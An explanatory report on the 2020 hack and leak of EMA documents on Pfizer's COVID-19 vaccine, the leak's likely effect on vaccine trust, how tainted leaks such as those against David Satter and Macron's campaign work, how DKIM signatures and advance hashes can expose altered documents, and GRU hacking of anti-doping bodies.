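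Somebody who read only this email would conclude that the public was about to receive a weaker product than the trial volunteers had. The amounts seem to support this. Each dose contained 30 micrograms of mRNA, so if the percentages refer to mass, the intact part fell from about 23 micrograms to between 16 and 17, a drop of roughly 30%. A reader who knew that the EU approved the vaccine just four weeks later, and who also saw the emails about political pressure, could easily conclude that the EMA had given way.

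Patnaik and Hordijk also found a large drop in the files, though their figures differ slightly from the official's. The trial batches ranged from 69% to 81%, while the early commercial ones averaged 59%, with some as low as 51%. The official's two numbers fall within these ranges, so they probably describe particular batches or an earlier set of results.

Tinari reports that the EMA responded to the problem by filing two major objections, along with many other questions. Officials also considered whether the problem might block approval, and whether the companies could resolve it with laboratory data or would have to run further clinical studies.

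On 25 November, two days after the first email, a second email reported that, according to an unnamed source in the United States, the latest batches were back at around 70–75%. This left the writer "cautiously optimistic" that more data could settle the matter. The batches were within the range that Patnaik and Hordijk give for the trial material, but still below the 78% in the first email. The leakers left the second email in the archive, so the misleading impression comes from reading one message on its own, not from the archive as a whole.

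### What the rest of the record adds

Patnaik and Hordijk write that the leaked files show the problem was solved, while NL Times reports that they do not indicate whether the EMA's questions were answered before approval. The second reading is safer, because in late November the most that anyone could report was cautious optimism, and approval was still almost four weeks away. The files may lack later emails because the leakers lost access after the EMA noticed the intrusion on 1 December, not because they withheld any.

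EMA's own published *Assessment report* (2020) contains most of the missing part of the story. It explains how the companies ran short of two of RNA's building blocks. They at first treated the amounts as non-critical because, in theory, they were adding more than enough of both. They increased the amounts only after further production runs and small-scale studies revealed the shortage.

The assessors' main safety concern was that cells might use the broken strands to make unintended proteins, which could provoke an unwanted immune reaction. The EMA judged this risk to be low for several reasons. Broken strands had also been present in the vaccine used in the main trial, where the safety results were acceptable. They came in many different forms, each far scarcer than the intact strand. Most of them probably lacked at least one of the two ends that a cell needs to read mRNA efficiently.

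Steve Pascolo, an mRNA researcher at the University Hospital of Zurich, told Patnaik and Hordijk that early BioNTech trials had produced immune responses with one microgram of mRNA. A dose with 16 micrograms intact would therefore probably have had some effect, but those early responses do not show that it would have matched the 95% efficacy of the main trial. Canada's health department told Tinari that Pfizer had investigated the cause and changed its process, after which the Canadian, American and European regulators had no remaining concern about mRNA integrity. Pfizer described the EMA's questions as part of normal regulatory review, according to Fierce Pharma's *Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine faced EMA manufacturing concerns ahead of emergency nod*.

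The EMA was still reviewing data on the vaccine's mRNA after approval. In its published report, the agency acknowledged that the commercial batches contained broken or modified mRNA at "somewhat higher levels" than the trial material, and that the companies had not studied these fragments well. It had demanded further data by July 2021. EMA's *Assessment report on the annual renewal of the conditional marketing authorisation* (2021) shows that the companies submitted the data in early August and the agency was still asking questions about them in October. It accepted the answers on 17 February 2022, nearly 14 months after approval, according to EMA's *Assessment report on the renewal of the marketing authorisation assessment report* (2022).

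### What remains unexplained

The regulators have never said how much intact mRNA they required. Tinari asked Pfizer, Moderna, the mRNA developer CureVac and several regulators what percentage they considered acceptable, and none gave a figure. The British, American, Canadian and European regulators said the criteria were confidential. Without knowing the limit, outsiders cannot tell how far below it a batch at 55% would have fallen, or how far above it one at 70% was.

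It is also unclear how much a lower proportion of intact mRNA would have reduced protection. The EMA told Tinari that efficacy depends on suitable amounts of intact mRNA, but did not comment on how broken strands might affect efficacy. The companies had demonstrated efficacy with vaccine made by the earlier process, and the EMA relied on evidence that the commercial vaccine was physically, chemically and biologically similar.

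Tinari wrote that it was unclear how the EMA's concerns had been satisfied and whether the events of November amounted to a near miss. The first point is too strong, since the published assessment explains the repair and why the EMA accepted it, but the second is fair. Pfizer would not discuss the cause with her, which left open whether the problem could recur, although the company stressed that an official German laboratory also tested each batch before release.

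Barbara Mintzes, a specialist in drug regulation at the University of Sydney, asked Patnaik and Hordijk why these production issues had become public only through a leak. The EMA had in fact described them in its published assessment, but without the percentages, so the stolen emails became the public's only source for the numbers. If a leaker had changed 55% to 35%, nobody outside the companies and the regulators could have used the assessment to prove it.

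## Did the leak reduce trust in vaccines?

The leak probably did not reduce trust in vaccines by much. After the stolen papers became news in January 2021, willingness to take a COVID-19 vaccine rose in France and Germany and held steady in the Netherlands. But willingness had already been rising for other reasons, and the published survey results do not separate people who had heard of the leak from those who had not, so a small loss of trust could have gone unnoticed.

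### The Dutch assessment

The Dutch Ministry of Health's memo on the leak dates from the last days of January 2021. According to its title, the leak was not undermining Dutch trust in vaccines "for now" ("vooralsnog").

The ministry's analyst wrote that the leak had made the Dutch news but caused little reaction. Conspiracy theorists, virus sceptics and activists had shared reports of the hack widely, but without attaching the documents. They were especially interested in the alleged pressure from the European Commission, though they had already moved on to other stories. Hardly anyone else paid attention, even after Follow the Money published its article on 22 January. The analyst added that recent research showed willingness to be vaccinated was growing.

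The analyst still thought it was too early to conclude that the leak had no effect, because the hackers could release more material. Leakers often wait until their material will do the most damage, and the analyst called the EMA's upcoming approval of AstraZeneca's vaccine a perfect opportunity.

The memo cites a weekly internet-monitoring bulletin from the NCTV, the Dutch government's counterterrorism coordinator, for its claim about sharing. Analysts who monitor the internet this way can see which stories circulate in which groups and how quickly interest fades, but they can't see most private messages or tell whether someone who silently read a post became more doubtful. The people who shared the story mostly distrusted the vaccines already, so even heavy sharing among them might not have changed how many people got vaccinated.

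The rise in willingness is also weaker evidence about the leak's effect than it seems. A separate research summary from the Dutch Ministry of Health reports willingness of 48% in mid-November and 75% on 5–11 January. The EMA did not confirm the leak until 12 January, so very few of the people surveyed could have known about it.

### Surveys taken after the news broke

Later polls are more useful. The Dutch ministry's *Conclusies externe peilingen corona* (2021) collects results from several pollsters. In a Kantar Public survey from 13 to 26 January, 76% of Dutch people said they would definitely or probably take the vaccine. Another firm, Validators, reported a stable two-thirds up to early February. By 9 March the figure in the ministry's own monitor was seven in ten, unchanged over two weeks, according to *Samenvatting uitkomsten vaccinatiemonitor* (2021). About three in ten people had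 worries about vaccination, including side effects, which vaccine they would get, how well the vaccines worked and the pace of the programme.

In France, 54% of respondents to the CoviPrev survey of 18–20 January intended to get vaccinated, up from 40% in mid-December. Le Monde had reported on the leaked papers only days before the survey. The survey dates come from Santé publique France, the national public health agency, and the percentages come from the regional health agency ARS Nouvelle-Aquitaine.

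The best-timed international survey is the Hamburg Center for Health Economics' *Fifth wave of surveys in January 2021* (2021), which covered more than 7,000 people in seven European countries between 19 January and 1 February. Willingness to be vaccinated had risen in every country since November, and so had the belief that the vaccines were safe. *Fact boxes that inform individual decisions* (Rebitschek, Ellermann and colleagues, 2022) and the polling company YouGov also found increases in Germany.

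| Country | Willing before the news | Willing afterwards | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 75% (5–11 January) | 76% (13–26 January) | Dutch Ministry of Health; Dutch Ministry of Health |
| France | 40% (mid-December) | 54% (18–20 January) | ARS Nouvelle-Aquitaine |
| France | 27% (December) | 52% (early March) | YouGov |
| Germany | 57% (November) | 62% (19 January–1 February) | Hamburg Center for Health Economics |
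| Germany | 54% (late November) | 65% (mid-February) | Rebitschek and colleagues |
| Germany | 58% (December) | 68% (early March) | YouGov |

The levels differ between rows because the pollsters worded their questions differently, so only the change within each row is informative. The change for the Netherlands is rough because its two figures come from different surveys.

These results make a large loss of trust unlikely, but a small one could easily have gone undetected. The Hamburg survey had about 1,000 respondents per country, which gives a margin of error of roughly three percentage points for each result and four for the change between two waves. The survey could not have detected a one-point drop in Germans' willingness to be vaccinated. The leak also coincided with the start of vaccination, which gave people a strong reason to reconsider. Willingness might have risen slightly faster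 without the leak.

Rebitschek and colleagues found that the share of people in Germany who would "probably" or "definitely" refuse the vaccine fell until vaccinations began, then stayed at about 21% through January and February. The leak might have had a small effect by keeping some of these people from changing their minds. A simpler explanation is that people who were easily persuaded had already decided to accept the vaccine.

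In the Hamburg survey, 78% of people who followed the news very closely wanted the vaccine, compared with 42% of those who were less informed. The first group was presumably more likely to have heard about the leak, so ordinary news coverage evidently did not turn most of its audience against vaccination. But people in this group may already have been more favourable to vaccines.

### Trust in the regulator

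The leak damaged the EMA more directly than the vaccine, but none of these figures measures trust in the EMA. *Understanding a national increase in COVID-19 vaccination intention, the Netherlands* (Sanders, Spruijt and colleagues, 2021) shows why that trust matters. Of 3,383 Dutch people who were undecided in February 2021, 1,197 had decided to get vaccinated by March and 258 had decided against it.

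In February the researchers had asked how strongly these people agreed that a vaccine approved for the Dutch market was safe. Each step up the five-point scale was associated with 1.31 times the odds of moving to "yes" rather than staying undecided, and 0.71 times the odds of moving to "no". If the relationship is causal, a leak that lowered a doubter's confidence in approval by one step would cut the odds of a "yes" by about a quarter. An invitation to get vaccinated was a much stronger predictor, associated with more than four times the odds of a "yes".

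The researchers first asked this panel about approval in February, after the leak, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. But some people already distrusted the process in November 2020, when respondents who did not want the vaccine wrote that it had come to market too quickly. The leaked emails about political pressure would have confirmed that suspicion, which may explain why sceptics shared this part of the story eagerly.

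### What experiments can add

Researchers can isolate the effect of a message by choosing at random who sees it. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* (de Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues, 2022) reports three randomised experiments run in June and July 2021 with people who had not yet had a COVID-19 vaccine.

In the first study, 1,269 people from six mainly English-speaking countries each read three headlines. One group's headlines included an invented story against the vaccine, such as a Pfizer whistleblower's suspicious death. Another group's included an invented story in its favour, and a control group saw only neutral, true headlines. Participants then rated their intention to get vaccinated from 1 to 7. The averages were almost identical, at 4.99 after the hostile story, 5.01 after the favourable one and 4.96 in the control group.

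The second experiment used true headlines, including one about rare blood clots after AstraZeneca's vaccine. The unfavourable ones again made no significant difference. In the third, with 1,548 people, some participants saw the same invented story twice, about three days apart. They rated the hostile stories as more accurate than people who saw them once did, with an average of 2.56 out of 5 compared with 2.18. But they were no less willing to get vaccinated.

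An earlier experiment by Loomba and colleagues did find an effect. In September 2020 they showed participants in Britain and the United States five social media posts containing misinformation, and slightly fewer then said they would "definitely" get vaccinated. De Saint Laurent and colleagues point out that no vaccine was available yet, so the choice was hypothetical. Participants were also asked after each post whether it made them less inclined to get vaccinated, which may have influenced their answers. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes from the experiments as a whole that the average effect on intentions is small.

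None of this evidence measures the EMA leak's effect on trust. The participants read short headlines, whereas the leak consisted of official emails, most of which people encountered only through news reports. The leak also came in January 2021, when the vaccine existed but most Europeans were still waiting to be offered it. They may have been easier to sway than people who were still unvaccinated that June.

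Because the leaked material was mostly genuine, it could have done more harm than an invented story. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* describes a 2024 study in which Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated how Facebook posts affected Americans' vaccination intentions in early 2021. They tested 130 headlines on thousands of people, then used the results and each link's view count to predict the effect of 13,206 links. Stories that raised doubts but were not flagged as false by fact-checkers lowered intentions by an estimated 2.28 percentage points per user, compared with 0.05 points for flagged falsehoods.

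The difference came from audience size. According to CIDRAP, a health news service at the University of Minnesota, a flagged post did more damage per view, but few people saw one. More than 50 million users saw a single Chicago Tribune article about a doctor who died after vaccination. Authentic emails about a regulator's worries could have had a similar effect if they had reached as many people, but in the Netherlands, at least, they did not. If one adult in ten had read about the leak and 2% of those readers had changed their minds because of it, national willingness to be vaccinated would have fallen by 0.2 percentage points, far too little for any of the surveys to detect.

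### Later uses of the documents

CCDCOE states that disinformation campaigns about COVID-19 vaccines used the altered documents to undermine trust in the approval process, but it does not measure the effect. This only partly matches the Dutch memo, because the sceptics its analyst described were sharing reports about the hack, not the documents themselves.

The BMJ's article of March 2021 renewed coverage of the leaked material. The Brussels Times summarised it for general readers, including the figures on intact mRNA. It explained that the EMA had resolved its misgivings by the time of approval, but left out the agency's warning that the leakers had rearranged the material. It also reported that the hackers had sent the files to journalists, although The BMJ had established only that the senders were anonymous. National Daily, a Nigerian news site, reprinted the article as *Data leak shows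 regulators had major concerns about Pfizer's mRNA vaccine*. The headline is accurate, but people who read only the headline would not learn that the concerns had been settled.

Politicians' use of the leak is harder to trace. The German Greens asked their government about the theft in January 2021, but they were concerned about the security of vaccine supplies. Later that year, three members of the European Parliament questioned the EMA about its reviews of the mRNA vaccines. RAPS's *EMA responds to MEPs' inquiry on COVID vaccines, data integrity concerns* attributes part of their inquiry to a different BMJ investigation, about poor record-keeping at a contractor's trial sites in Texas, and does not mention the leaked papers. Criticism of the EMA after January 2021 therefore does not by itself show that the leak had an influence.

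### Should journalists have reported on the papers?

The leakers needed the press to reach the public. Mirko Gatto, the head of Yarix, told Patnaik and Hordijk that opponents of vaccination who wanted to do damage would go to a place like Twitter, because a black market is a poor place to reach the public. Whoever emailed the files to reporters and academics was presumably trying to reach a wider audience. The security consultant Lukasz Olejnik told Citeline's *Coronavirus Notebook*, "Someone clearly does not want Europeans to get vaccinated." On this view, every article about the leak helped the leakers, even a careful one. Journalists also could not check which pages the leakers had assembled from separate emails, and they were publishing just as governments were trying to persuade hesitant people to get vaccinated.

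However, the emails were authentic and concerned a vaccine that hundreds of millions of people would soon be offered. Tinari argued that they gave doctors a chance to consider how regulators should check the quality of mRNA vaccines, a subject that had received little attention. The EMA and Health Canada also gave useful answers about the broken mRNA when reporters asked.

Brook Baker, a law professor at Northeastern University, told Patnaik and Hordijk that openness about the evidence is critical to getting doctors and patients to accept a vaccine. The US regulator had broadcast its review meetings live. Patnaik and Hordijk suggest that the leak might have done less damage if the EMA's exchanges with Pfizer had been public from the start. This is plausible for the manufacturing problem, but more openness about company data would not have revealed the tense phone calls with the Commission.

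The case for reporting those calls was strongest, because they bore on the EMA's independence and the public had no other way to learn of them. The mRNA figures were also worth reporting, but only together with the later email about improved batches and the EMA's published explanation. Established outlets could not have contained the story by ignoring it, because the files were already circulating under titles such as "BIG DATA SCAM of Pfizer's vaccines". Without their coverage, sceptics could have interpreted the files unchallenged.

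## How do altered leaks work, and how can they be exposed?

Journalists who received the EMA papers had no originals to compare them with, so they could not tell which pages the leakers had changed. After an earlier leak, the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital espionage, obtained the original of a stolen document from its owner and compared it with the version that hackers had published. *Tainted Leaks* (Hulcoop, Scott-Railton et al., 2017) describes the differences and coins the term "tainted leaks" for "the deliberate seeding of false information within a larger set of authentically stolen data".

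### The theft of David Satter's email

The document belonged to David Satter, a journalist and critic of the Russian government, which banned him from the country in 2013. On 5 October 2016 he received an email disguised as a Google security warning, saying that somebody had his password. A second one followed two days later. The link behind its "change password" button looked safe because it began with a genuine Google address, but it led to a fake login page. Satter typed in his password, which was all the attackers needed because he had temporarily switched off two-step verification.

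Shortly afterwards, Google recorded a login to his account from an address in Romania. The server at that address also hosted the fake login page. Hulcoop and colleagues think the attackers probably programmed the server to copy the mail of anyone who entered a password on that page.

On 22 October, CyberBerkut, which presents itself as a group of pro-Russian activist hackers, published several of Satter's documents on its blog. The researchers noticed changes in only one, a report to the National Endowment for Democracy, an American foundation, about an investigative reporting project at the US government-funded broadcaster Radio Liberty.

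### What the editors added and removed

Satter's original listed 14 articles, all from Radio Liberty, on history, economics and politics. The published version listed 24. Nearly all of the ten additions were real articles, but they had nothing to do with the project. They were mainly about corruption among President Vladimir Putin's friends and associates, and four were by Alexei Navalny, the anti-corruption activist and opposition politician.

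The editors also removed or changed references to Radio Liberty throughout, so that the report seemed to describe a secret programme of paid articles in many outlets. They cut a note about one of the broadcaster's translators, which would have contradicted this story, and changed dates and totals to fit the longer list. A suspicious reader who looked up one of the added articles would usually have found it, even though Satter's project had not paid for it.

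One insertion suggested inside knowledge because it said that the newspaper Vedomosti would publish an article on 24 or 25 October, after the leak. Whoever altered the text might have learned of the article by spying on journalists, but Hulcoop and colleagues never found a published article that matched, so the claim may have been an invention or a wrong guess.

CyberBerkut presented the report as proof that the United States was trying to start a "colour revolution" in Russia, like the protest movements in other former Soviet states in the early 2000s. Russia's state news agency, RIA Novosti, and Sputnik Radio repeated the story and quoted people who blamed the CIA. RIA Novosti cited "over 20" reports meant to discredit Putin and his circle, a number that matches only the altered version. Other Russian-language outlets claimed that Satter had ordered the articles by Navalny's foundation.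 The researchers traced where the story appeared but did not measure how many people believed it.

CyberBerkut had used the same method a year earlier on files from the Open Society Foundations, an American grant-making organisation that also helps to fund the Citizen Lab. The editors added Navalny's foundation to a budget and a funding strategy, which made it look foreign-funded. In one table they mistakenly put a dollar amount in the column for approval dates, and in the strategy they changed "news site" to "news sites" but left "an" in front of it. The website DC Leaks later published unaltered copies of some of the files. The magazine Foreign Policy noticed the discrepancies, and the Citizen Lab confirmed them against originals from the Open Society Foundations.

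### How large was the campaign, and was it Russian?

Hulcoop and colleagues found other targets through a weakness in Tiny.cc, the link-shortening service the attackers used. The service assigned codes in sequence, so links created at about the same time had neighbouring codes. The researchers checked about 4,000 codes near each of Satter's two links, then searched around a link from an earlier attack on a journalist at the investigative website Bellingcat. They found 223 malicious links aimed at 218 targets, with connections to at least 39 countries. The targets included a former Russian prime minister, ambassadors, military officers and heads of energy companies. At least 21% were journalists, academics, activists or other members of civil society.

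The real total could be much higher, because the researchers searched only near links they already knew. Testing every possible code at one per second would have taken about 66 years.

Most of the evidence for Russian involvement is circumstantial. The targets worked on subjects that mattered to the Russian government. The addresses of the fake login pages closely resembled ones that security companies had linked to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU. The links also encoded each target's details in the same way as the links used in March 2016 to phish Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. But another group could have copied the addresses or used the same phishing software.

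Hulcoop and colleagues consider the evidence for Russian state sponsorship strong but not conclusive. They also do not know how Satter's report got from his inbox to CyberBerkut's blog, so the people who stole it may not be the ones who altered it.

### The Macron campaign leak

In May 2017 hackers and online activists tried several kinds of deception against Emmanuel Macron, then a candidate for the French presidency. The fullest account is Jeangène Vilmer's *The “Macron Leaks” Operation* (2019). Attackers had been sending phishing emails to Macron's staff since December 2016, some with links to lookalike addresses such as onedrive-en-marche.fr. They broke into the email accounts of at least five of his colleagues.

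The first documents to appear were two forgeries, which an anonymous user of the forum 4chan posted on 3 May, two hours before the final televised debate. They suggested that Macron had a company on the Caribbean island of Nevis and a secret bank account in the Cayman Islands. His opponent, Marine Le Pen, alluded on air to an offshore account. Researchers and journalists soon proved that the papers were fake.

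The stolen files followed on Friday 5 May, when links to 15 gigabytes of data appeared on a file-sharing site at 7.59 pm. French law prohibited candidates from making public statements from midnight until the polls closed on Sunday, so the campaign had four hours to respond.

One folder, named "Macron_201705", contained documents from 2002 about a maker of SIM cards and a Lebanese-French businessman. The name implied that the folder held current papers about the candidate, but neither the company nor the businessman had any connection with Macron, who was a student in 2002. A tweet that used the folder to suggest Macron was arming the Islamic State received almost 2,000 retweets.

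Jeangène Vilmer also writes that the hackers altered some messages, for example to hint that Macron used cocaine. The public evidence for this is weaker than in Satter's case, because nobody has published the originals beside the altered versions. The campaign said on the night of the leak that people had mixed fake documents with authentic ones on social media to sow "doubt and misinformation" (Fortune, 2017). But the campaign had also planted fakes among its own files to mislead intruders, according to DW, so an outsider who found a fake in the archive could not tell which side had made it.

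France took eight years to name a culprit. In June 2017 the head of its cybersecurity agency said the attack was so simple that practically anyone could have carried it out. In 2019 Jeangène Vilmer judged that Russian intelligence and American far-right activists had probably both played a part. The French Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (2025) blamed the GRU, saying it had used APT28 to try to destabilise the 2017 elections. France had never publicly accused the group before, according to the Washington Examiner's *France accuses Russia of cyberattacks and election interference*. The ministry did not say who had altered the files or posted them.

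Macron won with 66.1% of the vote, so the leak did not decide the election, but with a margin of 32 percentage points it could have cost him several points without changing the result. The volume of online discussion is also a poor measure of the leak's effect. #MacronLeaks appeared in almost half a million tweets within 24 hours, but by Saturday many of them mocked the leak or linked it to Russia.

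### Five ways to mislead with stolen documents

These cases involve several techniques, which the table below lists from the lightest interference to the heaviest.

| Technique | What the leaker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Publishes genuine documents but withholds others that would change their meaning | An email that raises a problem, without the reply that solved it |
| Recombination | Puts genuine material from different sources together | Business papers from 2002 among Macron's campaign files |
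| False titles | Gives genuine material a misleading name or heading | The folder name "Macron_201705" |
| Edited text | Changes words or figures inside a genuine document | The ten articles added to Satter's report |
| Forged files | Creates an entire document | The papers about Macron's supposed offshore account |

By the EMA's final account, the vaccine leak involved the three lightest techniques: selection, recombination and added titles.

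Heavier tampering does not necessarily make a leak more effective. A forged bank document contains a claim that the bank, the supposed account holder or a specialist in bank documents can disprove. A selective leak may contain no false statements, so critics have to show what was left out.

### Why a few fakes are hard to deny

Genuine documents make the fakes around them more believable. A reporter who checks five emails from an archive and finds them all authentic will tend to trust the sixth. The security researcher Matt Tait explains in Lawfare's *The Macron Leaks* (2017) that Eastern Bloc intelligence services exploited this during the Cold War by mixing forgeries with the real papers they leaked to Western journalists. Tait was most concerned about a single invented paragraph in an otherwise genuine document. The victim would have to admit that the rest was real and deny only the damaging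 part, which a guilty person would also do.

The victim can issue a general denial within hours, as Macron's campaign did, but a specific one takes longer because somebody has to find the original of every disputed document and compare the two. The victim may also be unwilling to release the originals, or the law may forbid it, and meanwhile the story spreads. According to the Media Manipulation Casebook's *#MacronLeaks*, the people who spread the Macron files exploited the fact that news organisations could not verify so much material quickly.

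People whom the editors add to someone else's document find it even harder to deny the false claims. Navalny knew that Satter's project had not funded him, but he did not have the original report, so he could not have proved what it contained without Satter's help.

Denials can also backfire. Hulcoop and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that people who hear a rumour repeated, even in a correction, may find it more familiar and so more believable. A vague warning may lead readers to dismiss genuine documents along with the fakes. In the French case, this helped the victim. The electoral authority cited the presence of fakes when it asked the media not to pass on the leaked material, most of which was real.

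### Comparing the leak with the original

Comparing the leak with the original is the most informative test, because it shows exactly which words changed and often suggests why. It worked for Satter because he still had his report and was willing to share it. The original's owner must also be honest, since a dishonest owner could rewrite the "original" after the leak and accuse the leakers of forgery.

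Sometimes the leakers provide a second copy themselves, as they did with the Open Society files. Investigators can also look for traces of hasty editing, such as the misplaced dollar amount, but a careful editor leaves none.

### File metadata

Many files contain metadata, hidden information about when somebody created or changed them and with what software. Tait found that whoever prepared the Macron files had removed most of the metadata but made mistakes with nine spreadsheets. Their metadata showed that a user with a Russian name had edited them in a Russian version of Excel on 27 March 2017. Journalists later linked a man of that name to the GRU.

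This shows that somebody saved the spreadsheets after opening them in Russian software, but not what that person changed, if anything. Metadata is also easy to fake. Rob Graham, a cybersecurity consultant whom Jeangène Vilmer quotes, pointed out that someone who wanted to frame Russia could have inserted the name.

Leakers can avoid revealing a file's metadata by publishing pictures of the document. CyberBerkut posted Satter's report as screen captures, which do not contain the original file's metadata.

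### How a mail server signs an email

Emails can contain stronger evidence. Many mail servers add a digital signature called DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), designed to help receiving servers detect messages with forged senders. DKIM relies on hashes, which are short strings of characters calculated from a text or file. The same input always produces the same hash, and even a small change produces a very different one.

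For example, under the common SHA-256 method, the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" has a hash that begins with d7a8fbb3. If "dog" becomes "cog", the hash begins with e4c4d8f3.

The procedure appears in the technical standard by Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy (2011), in *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures*. In simplified form, it works as follows:

1. The sender's mail server calculates a hash of the message body, including any attachments, and records it in a new line of the email's header, the technical information at the top.
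2. The server calculates a second hash from selected parts of the header, such as the sender and subject, together with the new line that contains the first hash.
3. It signs the second hash with a private key, a secret number that the sender's organisation controls, and adds the signature to the header.
4. The recipient's server looks up the matching public key, which the organisation publishes in the internet's domain name system.
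5. The recipient's server recalculates both hashes. It checks the first against the recorded value and uses the public key to check the signature on the second.

Suppose an official's email consists of the sentence about the dog, and the server records d7a8fbb3. (A real server would also hash the line break at the end, so its value would differ.) A leaker changes "dog" to "cog". A journalist who has the whole email, including the header, recalculates the hash, gets e4c4d8f3 and sees that it does not match the recorded value.

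The leaker could replace the recorded hash with e4c4d8f3. But the second hash is computed partly from the recorded hash, so the second hash would change too, and the old signature would no longer match. To make a new signature, the leaker would need the organisation's private key.

Anyone with the email and the right public key can do this test without the victim's cooperation. Tait used the signatures on Uber receipts to prove that some emails in the Macron archive were genuine. In July 2017 WikiLeaks published a searchable version of the archive, having verified 21,075 emails with DKIM, according to VOA's *Wikileaks Publishes 20,000 Leaked Emails from Macron’s Campaign*. The full collection had 71,848 emails (Fortune, 2017), so about 29% passed.

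### What a signature cannot settle

The other 71% of the Macron emails may still have been genuine. Some mail servers do not sign their messages, and mailing lists often alter an email as they forward it, which breaks the signature. Crocker and colleagues note that there is no general way to tell whether an invalid signature was ever valid. Messages between staff may also be unsigned because they never leave the organisation's own system. Much of a regulator's internal correspondence could be unsigned for this reason.

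A valid signature shows that the signed content has not changed since a particular organisation's server signed it. An intruder can send signed mail from a hijacked account, so the signature does not show who typed the message. The standard also lets a server sign only the first part of a message, and a forger could then add text at the end without invalidating the signature.

The test also cannot show whether a leaker left out other relevant messages. If the EMA email about the drop in intact mRNA had carried a valid signature from the agency's server, readers would have known that nobody had changed the signed text since, but not that a second email reported better batches two days later.

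The test cannot be run on screenshots, because a picture of an email contains neither the header nor the exact text that the server hashed. A leaker who has the complete emails but publishes only pictures gives up an easy way to prove that the emails are genuine. Journalists can reasonably ask for the full files and be more suspicious if the leaker refuses. A refusal does not prove tampering, though, because the leaker may want to hide technical details that would help investigators.

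Weak DKIM keys are another problem. heise's *Emails* describes a 2024 study in which researchers examined a million popular domains and found DKIM keys for about 475,000. Almost half of the keys were 1,024 bits or shorter. The current rules set 1,024 bits as the minimum, according to SIDN's *Outdated DKIM keys are easy to crack*. The researchers broke a 512-bit key on a rented server for about €8 and used it to sign an email with a forged sender. Three mail providers, including Yahoo, delivered it. Someone who broke an organisation's old key could also produce a backdated forgery with a signature that appeared valid.

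### Should stolen emails be provable at all?

Some cryptographers consider it a defect that outsiders can verify stolen mail. In *KeyForge*, Specter, Park and Green argue that DKIM makes breaches more harmful because thieves can prove to buyers, blackmail victims or the public that the messages are real. They propose signatures that would work while an email was in transit but that anyone could forge later, so victims of a leak could plausibly deny that the messages were real.

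This would make theft less rewarding, but it would also remove a defence against tainted leaks. An organisation faced with an altered email can now challenge the leaker to produce a signed copy. Under the proposal, the leaker could forge a signature for the altered version. Deniability is probably worth more to a private person whose messages are embarrassing but harmless. A public body has more to gain from lasting signatures, because citizens have a legitimate interest in what its officials wrote and it needs to disprove forgeries.

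*DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)*, a draft standard by Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana (2026), would have an email's digital signature cover details of how the message travelled as well as its contents. If mail providers adopt it, a stolen email could contain more evidence of where its sender's server had sent it.

### Publishing hashes in advance

An organisation can also prepare for a leak by calculating a hash of each sensitive document when it is finished and publishing the hashes, or depositing them with someone trustworthy. The hashes do not reveal the text. After a leak, the organisation gives the original to an independent examiner, who recalculates its hash. If it matches the earlier value, the organisation cannot have rewritten the document after the leak. The examiner can then compare the original with the leaked version.

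The leaked file's hash is less useful because a mismatch with the original's hash does not prove tampering. A screenshot or a converted copy has a different hash even if nobody has changed a word.

Advance hashes can help against selective leaks too. If leakers publish an official's worry but omit the reply, the organisation can release the reply and prove that it predates the leak. This works only if the organisation hashed all its relevant correspondence, including routine emails that nobody expected to matter.

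Short or standardised documents need extra care. If the only unknown in a form is a whole-number percentage, an outsider can hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to each document before hashing it prevents this, as long as the organisation keeps the number secret until it needs to prove that the document matches its hash.

### Correcting a leak without causing another

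Even an organisation with perfect records may have to reveal more secrets to correct a misleading leak. The EMA, for example, would have had to release unpublished correspondence. Leakers could exploit this by altering a document to force its owner to disclose the rest.

The organisation can limit the damage by hashing each paragraph separately, so that it could prove one passage is genuine without revealing the others. It could also let an outside group examine the originals in confidence and publish only the differences, much as the Citizen Lab did for Satter. The public would then have to trust the examiner, who would hold another copy of the secret documents.

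## Which other testing bodies have states hacked?

Several Western governments have accused Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, of hacking the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) in 2016 and trying to hack the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in 2018. According to American prosecutors, the officers sent to hack the OPCW planned to target the Spiez laboratory in Switzerland next, which analyses samples for the OPCW. All three bodies were handling evidence that could incriminate Russia. Russia denies the accusations.

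The most detailed account is *United States of America v Aleksei Sergeyevich Morenets*, an October 2018 indictment of seven GRU officers in the US District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking* says that the charges are "merely accusations" and that the law presumes the defendants innocent.

### How hackers entered the anti-doping database

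The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), based in Montreal, coordinates drug testing in sport. Its database, ADAMS, holds test results, the whereabouts athletes must declare, and therapeutic use exemptions, which let athletes take a banned substance for a medical condition.

On 18 July 2016 an investigator appointed by WADA published the McLaren Report, which described how the Russian state had subverted drug testing around the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. WADA recommended excluding the Russian teams from the coming Games in Rio de Janeiro. According to the indictment, scans of WADA's network for weak points began the same day.

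On 4 August, eleven WADA employees received an email that appeared to come from the agency's chief technology officer and linked to a fake login page. About four clicked the link, according to the indictment. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, which investigated the breach, found that three mailboxes had been compromised. WADA shut the intruders out within hours, but they had been able to read the mailboxes for 31, 40 and 72 minutes (*Breach of the World Anti-Doping database*, 2018).

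One mailbox belonged to an employee who was going to Rio as an independent observer of the drug testing. In June the International Olympic Committee (IOC) had created an ADAMS account for him and emailed him the password. He hardly used the account, because he already had another, and he never changed the password. The IOC's email was still in his mailbox when the hackers got in.

WADA (2016) disclosed that in early August someone also accessed the ADAMS account of Yuliya Stepanova, the key whistleblower on doping in Russian athletics. The intruder could have learned where she was.

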